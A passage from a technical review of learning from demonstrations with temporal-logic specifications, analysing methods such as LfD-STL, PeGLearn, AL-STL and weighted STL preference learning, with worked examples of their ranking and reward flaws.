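so that the rules imitate the network as closely as possible while meeting the specification. The fitting procedure combines two quantities, the difference from the network's actions and the worst violation in the regions that Flow* computes. A linear rule can copy the network well near the states the agent visits at one particular step, even if it would be a poor substitute everywhere else. In a simulated building with nine rooms, a trained network hit a wall on its way round a circuit of four rooms, while the linear rules fitted to it completed the circuit with a proof.

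Once a subtask passes, VEL-∞ replaces that subtask's target region with the smaller region the agent can reach, which makes the next subtask easier to verify. A shortest-path search then chooses the cycle with the fewest steps.

Wang and Zhu verified policies for eight specifications in six environments. The largest environment is a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, with six variables for its position, tilt and speeds. The quadrotor has to keep flying between three points forever. The proofs assume that the dynamics are known and that random disturbances stay within a fixed range. If both assumptions hold, every run satisfies the specification.

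Wang and Zhu also compared VEL-∞ with five reinforcement learning methods for temporal-logic tasks, none of which gives a proof. VEL-∞ needed the fewest training steps on seven of the eight specifications. The closest competitor, DiRL, also divides a task into subtasks but needed about ten times as many training steps. However, DiRL cannot represent endless repetition, so Wang and Zhu unrolled each cycle five times, and DiRL had to learn new policies for similar trips. VEL-∞ learned each trip once and could safely reuse it because it had verified where the trip ends. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the proof from that of reuse, because it includes no method that trains one reusable policy per subtask without verifying it.

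## How are demonstrations ranked against a specification?

The methods described so far apply the specification to the learner, but it can also be used to evaluate the demonstrations. People who steer a robot by joystick differ in skill, and even good ones sometimes make mistakes. CEGAL gives every demonstration equal weight when it averages their features, regardless of quality. LfD-STL (learning from demonstrations with signal temporal logic), a framework that Puranic and colleagues presented in 2020, instead scores each demonstration against a set of STL formulas and builds a reward in which better demonstrations count for more. Puranic's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Sample-efficient and robust neurosymbolic learning from demonstrations*, gives the fullest account.

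The user supplies the demonstrations, the formulas and a priority order for the formulas. Puranic assumes that the agent can see its full state, that the formulas describe the task correctly, and that at least one demonstration satisfies every formula. The other demonstrations may be slow, incomplete or unsafe.

### Hard and soft requirements

A hard requirement concerns safety and usually has the form "always", such as a rule that a robot arm must stay inside its workspace. A soft requirement concerns performance. In Puranic's grid-world, where an agent has to cross a grid with obstacles, the hard requirement is

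G ( d_obs ≥ 1 ),

where d_obs is the number of cells between the agent and the nearest obstacle, counted along rows and columns. The soft requirements are to reach the goal, F ( d_goal < 1 ), and to reach it quickly. Reaching the goal therefore counts as soft, and an agent that never arrives breaks no hard rule.

A formula can easily fail to express the intended requirement. Puranic writes the speed requirement as F ( t ≤ T_goal ), where F means "eventually" and T_goal is the time limit. Every run satisfies this formula with the same robustness, T_goal, because t is 0 at the first step. Slow runs would fail if the formula used "always" instead of "eventually". The reported results do separate fast demonstrations from slow ones, so the program evidently computed something else. But LfD-STL takes the formulas as given, and Puranic acknowledges that if they don't match the task, the agent will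 learn to satisfy the formulas instead.

The priorities form a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Each point is a requirement, and each arrow runs from a more important requirement to a less important one. The ancestors of a requirement are all those from which one can reach it by following arrows. Its weight is

number of requirements − number of its ancestors.

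In the grid-world, avoiding obstacles takes priority over reaching the goal, which takes priority over speed. Their weights are 3, 2 and 1. Puranic normalises these, for example with the softmax function, which replaces each weight w by eʷ and divides by the total. This gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Each additional ancestor divides a requirement's normalised weight by e, or about 2.7.

The robustness values also need a common scale before they can be added. A car might satisfy a speed rule by 60 miles per hour and a steering rule by 1.6 degrees, and in a plain sum the speed would far outweigh the steering. Puranic maps each value into a fixed range, either with a piecewise linear function or with tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off towards −1 and 1. Tanh hardly distinguishes between large margins, turning 3 into 0.995 and 5 into 0.9999.

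A demonstration's score is the weighted sum of its scaled robustness values. If the values for the three requirements are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, the score is

0.665 × 0.5 + 0.245 × 0.8 + 0.090 × 0.2 = 0.55.

A second demonstration hits an obstacle but reaches the goal comfortably and fast, with values of −1, 0.9 and 0.6. Its score is −0.39.

### Turning the scores into a reward

Puranic calls a demonstration good if it satisfies every requirement and bad if it violates a hard one. In a good demonstration with L states, state number l receives the reward

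(l / L) × score,

so the reward rises along the path and leads the agent towards the goal. If the first demonstration above has five states, their rewards are 0.11, 0.22, 0.33, 0.44 and 0.55. In a bad demonstration, only the states that violate a hard requirement receive the score, and all others receive zero. The second demonstration thus puts −0.39 on the obstacle it hit and leaves the rest of its path alone, since those states may be perfectly useful.

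The program then ranks the demonstrations by score, giving the best one the largest number. It multiplies each demonstration's rewards by its rank and adds the results. In the example, the good demonstration has rank 2 and the bad one rank 1, so the goal gets a reward of about 1.1 and the obstacle gets −0.39. Finally, the program rescales the whole map.

When there are several bad demonstrations, multiplying scores by ranks can penalize a milder violation more than a worse one. For example, if two demonstrations score −0.39 and −0.30 and take the lowest two ranks, 1 and 2, the results are −0.39 and −0.60.

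The definitions also don't cover a demonstration that hits nothing but never reaches the goal. It is neither good nor bad, so neither rule applies. Puranic uses a few such demonstrations and calls them incomplete. In a later driving experiment, he labels six of eight demonstrations good, but four of the eight were too slow, so at least two of those labeled good missed a soft requirement.

### Does a safe demonstration always outrank an unsafe one?

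The weighted sum doesn't guarantee that good demonstrations always rank above bad ones, as Puranic claims it does. With the same weights as before, a demonstration with values of −0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 breaks the hard rule slightly but scores 0.23 because it does very well on the rest. A cautious demonstration with values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 keeps every rule and scores only 0.10.

Raising the weight of the hard rule makes such cases rarer but can't rule them out. As long as the soft requirements have any weight, a large margin on them can outweigh a small enough violation of the hard rule.

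The problem doesn't appear in the grid-world because violations there are never small. An agent that hits an obstacle is at distance 0, which gives a margin of −1, or −0.76 after tanh. Even with perfect values on the two soft requirements, its score would be about −0.17, below that of any good demonstration. In the driving experiment, however, the car must stay at least 3 units from an obstacle, and it can easily pass at 2.9, a violation of only 0.1.

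A wrong ranking also corrupts the reward. Puranic expects every bad demonstration to have a negative score, so that the agent learns to avoid its violating states. In the example, the bad demonstration's score is positive. The published rule gives the unsafe state a reward of 0.23 × 2, or about 0.47, and gives the goal 0.10 × 1 from the safe demonstration, so the unsafe state has the highest reward on the map.

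The dissertation repeats the claim that good demonstrations always rank first, but it also discusses what happens when a bad one ranks higher. Puranic argues that the learning stage compensates for the error by scoring the agent's own behaviour against the hard rules. This may not be enough, because if the agent commits the same slight violation, the deduction is 0.1, which leaves the unsafe state with a reward of about 0.37 before rescaling. The agent might still avoid that state, because a violation ends the episode and prevents it from earning later rewards.

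A later version learns the priorities from the demonstrations and has a ranking theorem, but the theorem covers only pairs in which one demonstration is at least as good as the other on every requirement. It does not cover the two demonstrations here, because the unsafe one is worse on safety and better on everything else. A simpler fix would be to sort the demonstrations first by whether they satisfy the hard requirements and then by score. The violating states would also need a negative reward, whatever the score.

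### Checking the run in progress

Once the reward is ready, the agent learns a policy by Q-learning with two changes. At each step, the program computes the robustness of the run so far for every hard requirement and adds these values to the reward. It also ends the episode as soon as the run violates a hard requirement.

Suppose, as before, that the agent must stay at least 1 away from obstacles and its distances over three steps are 3, 2 and 0.4. The program adds 2, 1 and −0.6 to the rewards for those steps and then stops the episode.

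This works well for "always" rules, because a run that has broken one cannot satisfy it later. Puranic also allows other types of hard requirements, such as requiring a patrolling robot to keep visiting some region. A run that has not yet reached the region may still do so, so the program can count a violation only after the deadline passes.

Puranic compares the added values to potential-based reward shaping, which speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. Reward shaping of this kind adds only the change in some quantity from one step to the next, so the additions largely cancel out over a run. LfD-STL adds the margin itself at every step, which can reward an agent for prolonging the run. This makes little difference on a small grid, because the margin is the smallest one so far and any route that passes right beside an obstacle brings it down to zero.

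The added values also depend on the whole run, while the Q-table has only one entry for each state and action. The same move can therefore earn different rewards depending on an earlier near-miss that the table doesn't record. Puranic sees it as an advantage that the framework never enlarges the state space, but this means the standard proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies.

In the dissertation, Puranic calls CEGAL "verification-in-the-loop" and LfD-STL's check "monitoring-in-the-loop". The names fit because CEGAL's model checker covers every run of a policy, while LfD-STL evaluates only the run in progress. Puranic acknowledges in a footnote that the final policy is checked only empirically.

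This concession matters more when the environment is noisy. In a grid without noise, a fixed policy can produce only one run from a given starting cell, so watching that run to the end fully verifies the policy for that cell. With noise, the same policy can produce a huge number of different runs, and a few successful ones are weak evidence that it satisfies the specification.

### The grid-world, FrozenLake and the mountain car

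In the grid-world experiments, users demonstrated the task by clicking on cells in a simple game. The maps ranged from 4 × 4 to 15 × 15 cells. On a 5 × 5 map without noise, one good and one bad demonstration were enough for the agent to learn a policy that met all the requirements. On maps of 7 × 7 and 10 × 10, Puranic used two good demonstrations, one bad and one incomplete, with similar results. Training took 3,000 to 10,000 episodes.

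On a 7 × 7 map with two goals that the agent could visit in either order, LfD-STL trained a separate policy for each leg of the trip. It tried every order of the goals and kept the one with the highest robustness on the soft requirements. Two slow but safe demonstrations were enough. The number of orders grows from 2 for two goals to 120 for five, unless the user fixes part of the order in advance.

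Q-learning agents with different settings produced the demonstrations for FrozenLake, the grid with holes that Ji and Filieri also used. Puranic then moved the holes, kept the goal in place, and trained a new agent on the changed map with the reward from the original map. On the 8 × 8 version, with four good demonstrations and one incomplete one, the agent learned to reach the goal on three such maps.

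This result is impressive for the framework as a whole but is a weak test of the ranking. The old reward still leads the agent towards the goal, but it doesn't reflect where the holes are now, and a demonstrated path may now cross one. The agent can learn about the new holes only from the checks on its current run, which use the new map.

For the mountain car, Puranic divided the positions and speeds into a 50 × 50 grid and used a single requirement, to reach the flag eventually. With two demonstrations, the agent needed fewer steps per training episode than ordinary Q-learning with a hand-written reward. Even its worst average was better than ordinary Q-learning's best. The simulator's own reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so a reward that rises along a successful path helps a great deal. But the demonstrations again came from a Q-learning agent that had already solved the task, and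 the comparison leaves out that agent's training.

### What the comparison with inverse reinforcement learning shows

Puranic's main comparison is with maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MCE-IRL). Many different rewards can explain the same demonstrations, and MCE-IRL chooses among them by requiring the resulting policy to match the demonstrations while otherwise being as random as possible. It needs nearly optimal demonstrations. The table gives Puranic's figures for how many demonstrations each method used and how long it took to infer the reward, rounded to a tenth of a second.

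| Environment | Demonstrations, LfD-STL | Demonstrations, MCE-IRL | Time, LfD-STL (s) | Time, MCE-IRL (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | 3 | 70 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 7 × 7 grid | 5 | 150 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| FrozenLake 4 × 4 | 4 | 150 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| FrozenLake 8 × 8 | 5 | 800 | 3.1 | 13.2 |
| Mountain car | 2–3 | 10–20 | 3.0 | over 60 |

LfD-STL is faster than MCE-IRL because it only evaluates formulas on the demonstrations, while MCE-IRL has to solve the MDP again each time it adjusts the reward.

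The difference in demonstrations is harder to interpret, because the two methods start with different information. The formulas for LfD-STL refer to the distance from the goal and from the nearest obstacle, so the user has already specified where both are and which one to avoid. MCE-IRL must infer this from the agent's movements. In these experiments it learns a separate reward for every state, 64 in total on the larger FrozenLake map, and the demonstrations must cover all the states.

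The standard for success also favours the formulas. Puranic judges both methods by how closely their reward maps resemble a "true" reward, which on the 5 × 5 grid is 2 at the goal, 0 at the two cells to avoid and 1 everywhere else. Anyone who can write the specification could write this map without demonstrations. Puranic compares the maps mostly by eye and gives no numerical threshold for a good enough match. The dissertation also gives inconsistent numbers of demonstrations for MCE-IRL on this grid, with "over 40" in one place and 70 in the table.

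The experiments show that a short specification can replace dozens or hundreds of demonstrations when the goal and the hazards are easy to name. They don't show that LfD-STL draws better conclusions from the same information. To test that, one could give MCE-IRL the distances to the goal and the nearest obstacle as features, which would leave it with two weights to learn instead of one for each state. Two other tests would be just as useful. Running LfD-STL's Q-learning with the formulas alone would show what the demonstrations add, and running it with every rank set to 1 would show what the ranking adds. The dissertation includes none of these comparisons.

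LfD-STL has a clear advantage regardless of the number of demonstrations, which is that it can use a failed one, because the formula identifies when it failed. A method that assumes nearly optimal demonstrations would try to imitate the same run. The two-goal task is also a fair success for LfD-STL. MCE-IRL could not recover a suitable reward for it from 300 demonstrations, because a reward that depends only on the current state can't reflect which goal the agent has already visited. LfD-STL avoids this problem by splitting the trip into legs.

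Writing the formulas takes work. LfD-STL relies on the user to do it, as Dreher and Asfour (2024) point out in *Learning Symbolic and Subsymbolic Temporal Task Constraints from Bimanual Human Demonstrations*. Their method learns constraints on the order and timing of actions from people's two-handed movements. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) go further in *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control* and infer an STL formula for the task from expert demonstrations. A formula inferred this way can't serve as an independent check on the demonstrations, because any mistake the experts share may end up in the formula.

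### Noise and continuous spaces

The first version worked only in discrete spaces, according to the project page *LfD with STL* (2021). The follow-up, *Learning From Demonstrations Using Signal Temporal Logic in Stochastic and Continuous Domains* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021), extends it to noisy environments and continuous ones such as driving.

In a noisy environment, an agent following a good demonstration will sometimes slip off the path. To draw it back, the new reward rule divides the demonstration's score by the probability that all its moves have their recorded outcomes. On a grid with 20% noise, a demonstration with nine states has eight moves, so this probability is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, and a score of 0.55 becomes 3.3. Each cell the agent could slip into also receives a small share of the reward, about 7% if the noise is equally likely to produce any of the other three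 moves.

This share can go to the wrong cells. If a good path runs beside an obstacle, the obstacle receives a small positive reward. Puranic acknowledges this and again relies on the checks during learning to correct it.

Dividing by the probability also favors longer demonstrations, because they have more moves that can go wrong. Suppose a second good demonstration takes a detour, so that it has 13 states and a score of 0.50. Its 12 moves have a probability of about 0.07, so division raises its score to 7.3. Multiplying by the ranks, 2 for the better demonstration and 1 for the detour, gives 6.6 and 7.3, so the worse demonstration has more influence on the reward. Puranic caps the largest rewards for numerical reasons, which limits the effect on very long demonstrations.

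On a 5 × 5 grid with 20% noise and four demonstrations from one user, the learned policy reached the goal in about 81% of 100 trials (standard error about four percentage points). Puranic doesn't say how many of the other runs hit an obstacle, which would break a hard requirement, and how many failed to arrive, which would break only a soft one. A model checker could have computed the exact probability of a collision, because the grid has only 25 cells and the experimenter knows the noise level. Judging by Zhou and Li's running times, this would probably have taken only seconds.

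Under the same noise, MCE-IRL needed around 300 demonstrations on the 5 × 5 grid and over 1,000 on the larger FrozenLake map. These figures have the same limitation as the earlier ones because only LfD-STL has access to the specification.

In a continuous space, two demonstrations almost never pass through the same state, so a table of rewards would be empty nearly everywhere. Puranic draws random samples around each demonstrated state, assigns them rewards based on how close they are to that state, and trains a neural network to predict the reward at any other point.

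In the test, a simulated car had to drive around an obstacle to a goal without leaving a 30 × 25 area. Users gave eight demonstrations, using either a steering wheel and pedals or a keyboard. Two were bad, one because the car went through the obstacle and the other because it left the road. With 20 samples around each state, the network's predictions closely matched the positions of the goal, the obstacle and the boundaries.

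However, the network's input included both the car's position and a label that identified the place as an obstacle, the goal, open road or out of bounds. Puranic assumes that a perception system would supply this label in practice. A network that receives it needs to learn little more than one typical reward for each label, so the match with the map is not surprising. The dissertation also reports no test drives by a car trained on this reward. The experiment therefore shows that the method can produce a sensible reward map in a continuous space, but it does not show that a policy trained on this reward would obey the hard rules.

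The reward in all these experiments is fixed before the agent starts to learn. If the demonstrations are poor or the ranking is wrong, the agent's later behaviour cannot correct the reward, and only the checks on its run in progress can steer it away from where the reward leads. In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis later evaluate the learner's behaviour as well as the demonstrators' and use both to improve the reward.

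## How do later ranking methods learn priorities and judge the learner?

LfD-STL needs a person to rank the requirements by importance, and it never revises the reward it infers. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2022) addressed the first limit in *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* with PeGLearn, an algorithm that learns the ranking from the demonstrations. Their later framework, AL-STL, addresses the second limit.

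### Inferring the order from the demonstrations

PeGLearn builds the same kind of graph that an LfD-STL user would draw by hand, with arrows from more important requirements to less important ones. It works as follows:

1. For each demonstration, compute the scaled robustness on every requirement.
2. Draw an arrow from each requirement to every other one on which the demonstration scored lower, and label it with the difference. Leave out differences below a small threshold ε, so that scores of 1.0 and 0.99 count as equal.
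3. Average the label of each arrow over all demonstrations, counting a missing arrow as 0.
4. If arrows now run both ways between two requirements, subtract the smaller label from the larger and keep only the arrow with the larger one. Drop any arrow whose label is below ε.

The weights then follow from the number of ancestors, as before.

For instance, the safe demonstration in the LfD-STL example had robustness values of 0.5 for avoiding obstacles, 0.8 for reaching the goal and 0.2 for speed. The other demonstration hit an obstacle and had values of −1, 0.9 and 0.6.

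| Arrow | Safe demonstration | Colliding demonstration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal → obstacles | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Goal → speed | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Obstacles → speed | 0.3 | – | 0.15 |
| Speed → obstacles | – | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The last two arrows run in opposite directions, so only speed → obstacles remains, with a label of 0.65. Reaching the goal gets a weight of 3, speed gets 2 and avoiding obstacles gets 1. The user had put obstacles first, and with the user's weights the safe demonstration scored 0.55 and the colliding one −0.39. With the learned weights, they score 0.63 and 0.66, so the colliding demonstration now ranks higher.

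Apart from the effect of ε, the label on a final arrow is the difference between the average robustness of the two requirements. The graph therefore ranks requirements by how well the demonstrators met them. If demonstrators often break a rule, the graph puts it at the bottom, however important it is. Puranic and colleagues assume that the demonstrations accurately reflect what the demonstrators intended, and an accidental collision violates this assumption. But PeGLearn is meant to work with imperfect demonstrations, which are the ones most likely to contain accidents.

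PeGLearn's ranking theorem covers only pairs of demonstrations in which one is at least as good as the other on every requirement. Its proof uses only the fact that no weight is negative, so random nonnegative weights would have the same guarantee. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the learned order to one produced by other nonnegative weights.

### PeGLearn on robots

On the grid-world with 20% noise, a policy trained with the learned graph succeeded in 80% of 100 trials, compared with 81% for the hand-drawn graph. Puranic and colleagues report that the two graphs were similar in this environment, so the user did not need to supply the ordering. They don't test equal weights, which might have worked just as well.

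A harder test used a simulator of the MiR100, a mobile robot for factories and warehouses. The robot had to reach a goal and avoid three obstacles, using 16 distance readings from a laser scanner. The starting point, goal and obstacles changed position from one episode to the next, so each demonstration had a different layout. Five requirements covered the goal, the obstacles, the time taken, and limits on forward and turning speed. Half of the 30 demonstrations ended in a collision or ran out of time.

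Puranic and colleagues compared the inferred reward with an expert-designed one, using two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. With PPO, the inferred reward led to success in 79% of 100 trials and the expert's in 81%. With D4PG, the success rates were 90% and 93%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The paper also describes 79% and 90% as improvements of 29 and 40 points over the demonstrations, of which 50% succeeded. That baseline means little because the demonstrations came from an agent at different stages of its training on an expert reward, so their success rate depended on when the experimenters recorded the agent. Like the grid experiment, this one doesn't include a graph with equal weights, and here there is no hand-drawn graph either. The experiment shows that the whole framework can match an expert's reward, but not that the learned priorities helped.

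### Do people agree with the graphs?

For a user study, one of the researchers recorded videos of 15 short drives in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. The requirements were to stay near the centre of the lane, obey the speed limit and keep a safe distance from the car in front. The 146 participants, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, had an average of 22 years' driving experience. Each watched five of the videos, rated the driver on every requirement and then ranked the requirements based on the overall driving.

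Puranic and colleagues measured disagreement by the Hamming distance, the share of positions at which two orderings differ. They compared PeGLearn with a random ordering and with a method that clusters the demonstrations using K-means, then ranks the requirements by the weights of a support vector machine.

| Source of the ordering | Average distance from participants' orderings |
|---|---|
| PeGLearn | 0.475 |
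| Random | 0.660 |
| K-means and support vector machine | 0.724 |

PeGLearn agreed with the participants significantly better than either alternative, but it still got nearly half of the positions wrong. The clustering method is also a weak competitor, since its average distance was larger than that of random guessing.

The study also tests judgements of how well a driver met each requirement, which is narrower than testing priorities. A participant who ranks lane-keeping first after watching a video has judged that the driver was best at it, not that it matters most. The survey did ask participants how they would prioritise the requirements if they were driving themselves, but the paper's hypotheses concern the orderings for the driving they watched.

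How the formulas are written can also determine their ranking. The safe-distance rule in CARLA uses a signal that is 0 when the car is safe and 1 when it is too close, and requires the signal to be at most 0. A driver who always keeps a safe distance therefore has a robustness of 0, the highest possible value. Staying near the centre of the lane can give a positive robustness. So on a flawless drive, safe distance can never rank above lane-keeping, and it ranks below if lane-keeping's robustness exceeds ε.

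PeGLearn can use human ratings instead of formulas. Puranic and colleagues applied it to an expert's ratings of eight surgeons operating a surgical robot, on six criteria such as smoothness and respect for tissue (the force they applied). In the graph for the most experienced surgeons on knot-tying, overall performance ranked above respect for tissue. The researchers suggest that these surgeons concentrate more on efficiency because they often operate several times in a row. But a robot trained with this graph would get less reward for being gentle, and few patients would choose that ranking. The experiment produced only graphs and did not train a robot with them.

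### Updating the reward from the agent's own runs

If all the demonstrations are slow, a reward inferred by PeGLearn tells the agent little about what a fast run looks like. In AL-STL, Puranic and colleagues let good runs by the agent replace the demonstrations. The program stores the best runs so far in a set called the frontier, which at first contains only the demonstrations. Each cycle has four steps:

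1. Apply PeGLearn to the frontier and infer a reward from the resulting graph.
2. Train the agent by reinforcement learning on this reward, with an additional term that measures how well each run meets the requirements.
3. Run the new policy several times and score these candidate runs.
4. If the candidates score better than the frontier, for instance on average, update the frontier. The program either replaces it with the candidates or merges the two sets and keeps the runs that beat the frontier's old average.

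The cycles stop when the frontier no longer improves or after a fixed number.

The score in steps 2 to 4 is the performance-graph advantage. For a run with robustness values ρ₁, …, ρₙ, it equals

(ρ₁ + … + ρₙ) − λ × (the sum of |ρᵢ − ρⱼ| over all pairs),

where λ is a constant from 0 up to but not including 1. The first part rewards large margins, and the second penalises uneven ones. Puranic and colleagues give the example of two runs with values [3, 0, 1] and [2, 1, 1]. Both sum to 4, but the pairwise differences add up to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 for the first run and 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for the second. At λ = 0.3 the scores are 2.2 and 3.4, so the more balanced run wins.

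The penalty also counteracts a side effect of PeGLearn's weighting. PeGLearn gives the largest weight to whichever requirement the stored runs already meet best, so without the penalty the loop could keep improving the agent's strongest point. If the agent eventually satisfies every requirement equally well, the arrows disappear and the weights become equal. This happened on FrozenLake, where the three weights each converged to 1/3.

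### Choosing λ

A second example in the paper compares [−1, 2, −1], which meets one of three requirements, with [−1, −1, −1], which fails all three. Puranic and colleagues use it to show that an agent that only minimised the differences would choose the run that fails every requirement, which they call undesirable.

Their full objective can produce the same outcome. The first run has a sum of 0 and differences of 6, so it scores −6λ. The second has a sum of −3 and no differences, so it scores −3. For any λ above 0.5, the second run scores higher even though it fails every requirement. At λ = 0.9, which the researchers use for three of their four manipulation tasks, the scores are −5.4 and −3.

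Raising the best of n values by one unit adds 1 to the sum but n − 1 to the differences, so doing better on the strongest requirement lowers the score if λ exceeds 1/(n − 1). This limit is 0.5 for three requirements and 0.25 for five. For two it is 1, so the problem cannot arise. All four manipulation tasks have two requirements, so λ = 0.9 did not cause this problem in them, but it would be too high for a task with three.

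But a small λ can make the objective prefer an unsafe run. LfD-STL wrongly ranked the slightly unsafe run [−0.1, 0.9, 0.9] above the cautious run [0.1, 0.1, 0.1]. With this objective, the first scores 1.7 − 2λ and the second 0.3, so the safe run scores higher only if λ is above 0.7. The researchers' own example needs a λ below 0.5, so no single value gives the right answer in both cases.

### Results on robot arms

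In the first of the four simulated tasks, a Panda robot arm has to move its hand to a target. In the second, a surgical robot has to reach a needle with much greater precision. In the third, the Panda arm has to place a cube at a target position, and in the fourth it has to open a door. The first three tasks require reaching the goal eventually and within a time limit. The time limit is written with "always", which avoids the flaw in the grid-world's speed formula. The door task requires the hand to reach the handle and the hinge to turn far enough.

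Each task used five demonstrations, some of which failed. The table also gives the numbers for earlier methods based on inverse reinforcement learning and on imitation learning, which copies the demonstrator's actions directly.

| Task | Successful demonstrations | Success in tests, AL-STL | Demonstrations, inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations, imitation learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
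| Reach a target | 5 of 5 | over 99% | 50 | 50 |
| Reach a needle | 5 of 5 | over 99% | 100 | 100 |
| Place a cube | 4 of 5 | 96% | 16 | 20 |
| Open a door | 3 of 5 | 100% | 16 | 100 |

The success rates are high. The formula for the cube task specifies only where the cube should end up, but the arm learned to pick it up when the target was in the air and to push it when the target was on the table.

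The comparison of demonstration counts is less convincing. The counts for the other methods come from earlier publications, and most are the number of demonstrations those experiments used rather than the fewest that would have worked. On the door task, the method listed with 16 demonstrations also succeeded with 4, one fewer than AL-STL used, although its training was less stable.

As with LfD-STL, the formulas also supply information that the other methods lack, in this case the distance to the target. On the first three tasks, the agent also used hindsight experience replay, which lets an agent learn from a failed run by treating the place it reached as the goal. With this technique, an agent can learn to reach targets without any demonstrations. The paper does not report a run of the same agent with the formulas but no demonstrations, which would have shown whether the five demonstrations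 were needed. It also does not report a run with the reward fixed after the first cycle, which would have isolated the benefit of updating the reward.

None of the four tasks has a safety rule, so these results provide little evidence about whether closing the loop makes an agent safer. Puranic later added a safe-navigation task and a cabinet-drawer task in the dissertation. On FrozenLake, which does have unsafe cells, AL-STL succeeded every time with five demonstrations, but that version of the task had no noise.

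### Does each cycle improve the policy?

Puranic and colleagues argue that AL-STL improves the policy and the reward in every cycle. They assume, as in LfD-STL, that the formulas are accurate and that at least one demonstration satisfies them all. They also assume that the agent never stops exploring.

The proof concerns the frontier's average score. Suppose the frontier's runs score 0, 1 and 2, averaging 1, and the candidates score 0.5, 2 and 2, averaging 1.5. Because the candidates' average is higher, the program merges the two sets and keeps only runs that score above the frontier's old average of 1. The three remaining runs all score 2, so the average rises to 2. The new average must be higher because the program discards every run at or below the old one.

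This is true of the stored runs, but not necessarily of the policies. In a noisy environment, a policy no better than the last one can produce a few lucky runs, which the merge keeps. In three of the four manipulation tasks, the frontier and the candidate set held only five runs each. The next policy, trained on a new reward, may also do worse. The frontier then stays the same, but the published algorithm returns the policy from the final cycle, which may not be the one that produced the best runs. CEGAL avoids this by keeping every policy that has passed its check and choosing among them at the end. AL-STL doesn't check policies this way, and Puranic and colleagues list verification and probabilistic guarantees as future work.

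### Weights that cannot hide a violation

PeGLearn and AL-STL both add robustness values together, so they share LfD-STL's weakness that a large margin can hide a violation. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, avoid the sum. They keep the ordinary rule that "and" takes the smallest value, but multiply each value by a positive weight first:

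score(φ₁ and φ₂) = min(w₁ρ₁, w₂ρ₂).

A positive weight can't change a sign, so a run that breaks either requirement always scores negative and a run that meets both always scores positive. Whatever the weights, [−0.1, 0.9, 0.9] ranks below [0.1, 0.1, 0.1], and [−1, 2, −1] never ranks below [−1, −1, −1].

The guarantee covers the formula as a whole, so it doesn't separate hard requirements from soft ones. Suppose one run avoids obstacles but misses its time limit by 0.5, and another is on time but breaks the obstacle rule by 0.1. Both scores are negative, and with equal weights the unsafe run ranks higher, at −0.1 against −0.5. The unsafe run ranks lower only if the obstacle rule has more than five times the weight of the time limit.

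The weights come from people's judgements about pairs of runs, and these judgements could correct such a case. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) infers the weights from users' choices because users find it hard to interpret weights and express their preferences in temporal logic. That earlier method searched for weights by gradient descent or random sampling. Karagulle and colleagues instead look for the weights that put the most pairs in the right order. Taking logarithms turns the products of weights and robustness values into sums, so a standard solver for mixed-integer linear programs can handle the problem. A logarithm needs a positive number, so they first remove the parts of the formula whose sign differs from that of the whole. Those parts cannot affect the score under any weights.

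In a small navigation test with five pairs of runs, reversing one preference changed the robot's route. A larger test used Formula 1 races at Monza. Karagulle and colleagues wrote a formula about starting position, lap times, pit stops, distance covered and the gap to the car ahead, and learned its weights from the results of 2021, 2022 and 2024. They then used the weighted formula to rank the cars in the 2025 race from their full race data. The table gives the percentage of pairs of cars ranked in the right order. The figures for random sampling are averages over 1,000 repetitions.

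| Cars included | Method | Training races | 2025 race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only | Random sampling | 86.7 | 82.5 |
| Finishers only | Solver | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| All cars | Random sampling | 81.2 | 78.8 |
| All cars | Solver | 85.3 | 85.3 |

The solver fitted the training races better than random sampling did, both for finishers and for all cars. On the new race, it did slightly worse for finishers and better for all cars. The second difference isn't clear either, because random sampling's results for all cars varied so much (a standard deviation of 10 points). The choice of requirements had a larger effect. When Karagulle and colleagues removed lap times from the formula, the solver still ordered 90.2% of pairs correctly in the training races with all cars included, but only 64.7% in 2025.

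Other recent work requires people to specify less in advance. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) learns preferences between whole formulas, and *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) infers the specification itself.

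## Can language models be trained on rankings from a model checker?

Karagulle and colleagues learn their weights from people's choices between pairs of runs. Developers often fine-tune language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, but collecting enough choices takes a lot of work. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) uses a model checker to rank the answers instead. The language model writes driving instructions, the model checker counts how many traffic rules they satisfy, and training makes answers with higher counts more likely. The count covers every run that the instructions allow in a model of the traffic, whereas LfD-STL scores a demonstration on one recorded run.

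### From driving instructions to an automaton

A model checker can't process ordinary English, so the method first turns each answer into a finite automaton. This is a policy with a fixed number of internal states, like the finite-state controllers of Carr and colleagues. The whole procedure works as follows:

1. Ask the language model for numbered steps for a task, such as turning right at a traffic light, and sample several answers.
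2. Ask the same language model to rephrase each answer in a fixed vocabulary of ten observations, such as "car from left", and four actions (stop, turn left, turn right and go straight).
3. Split each step into verb phrases and keywords such as "if", using an earlier algorithm called GLM2FSA. Each step becomes one state of the automaton.
4. Combine the automaton with a model of the environment, and use the model checker NuSMV to test the result against 15 LTL formulas from every possible starting state.
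5. Compare the answers to each task two at a time. The answer that satisfies more formulas wins.
6. Fine-tune the language model on these pairs.

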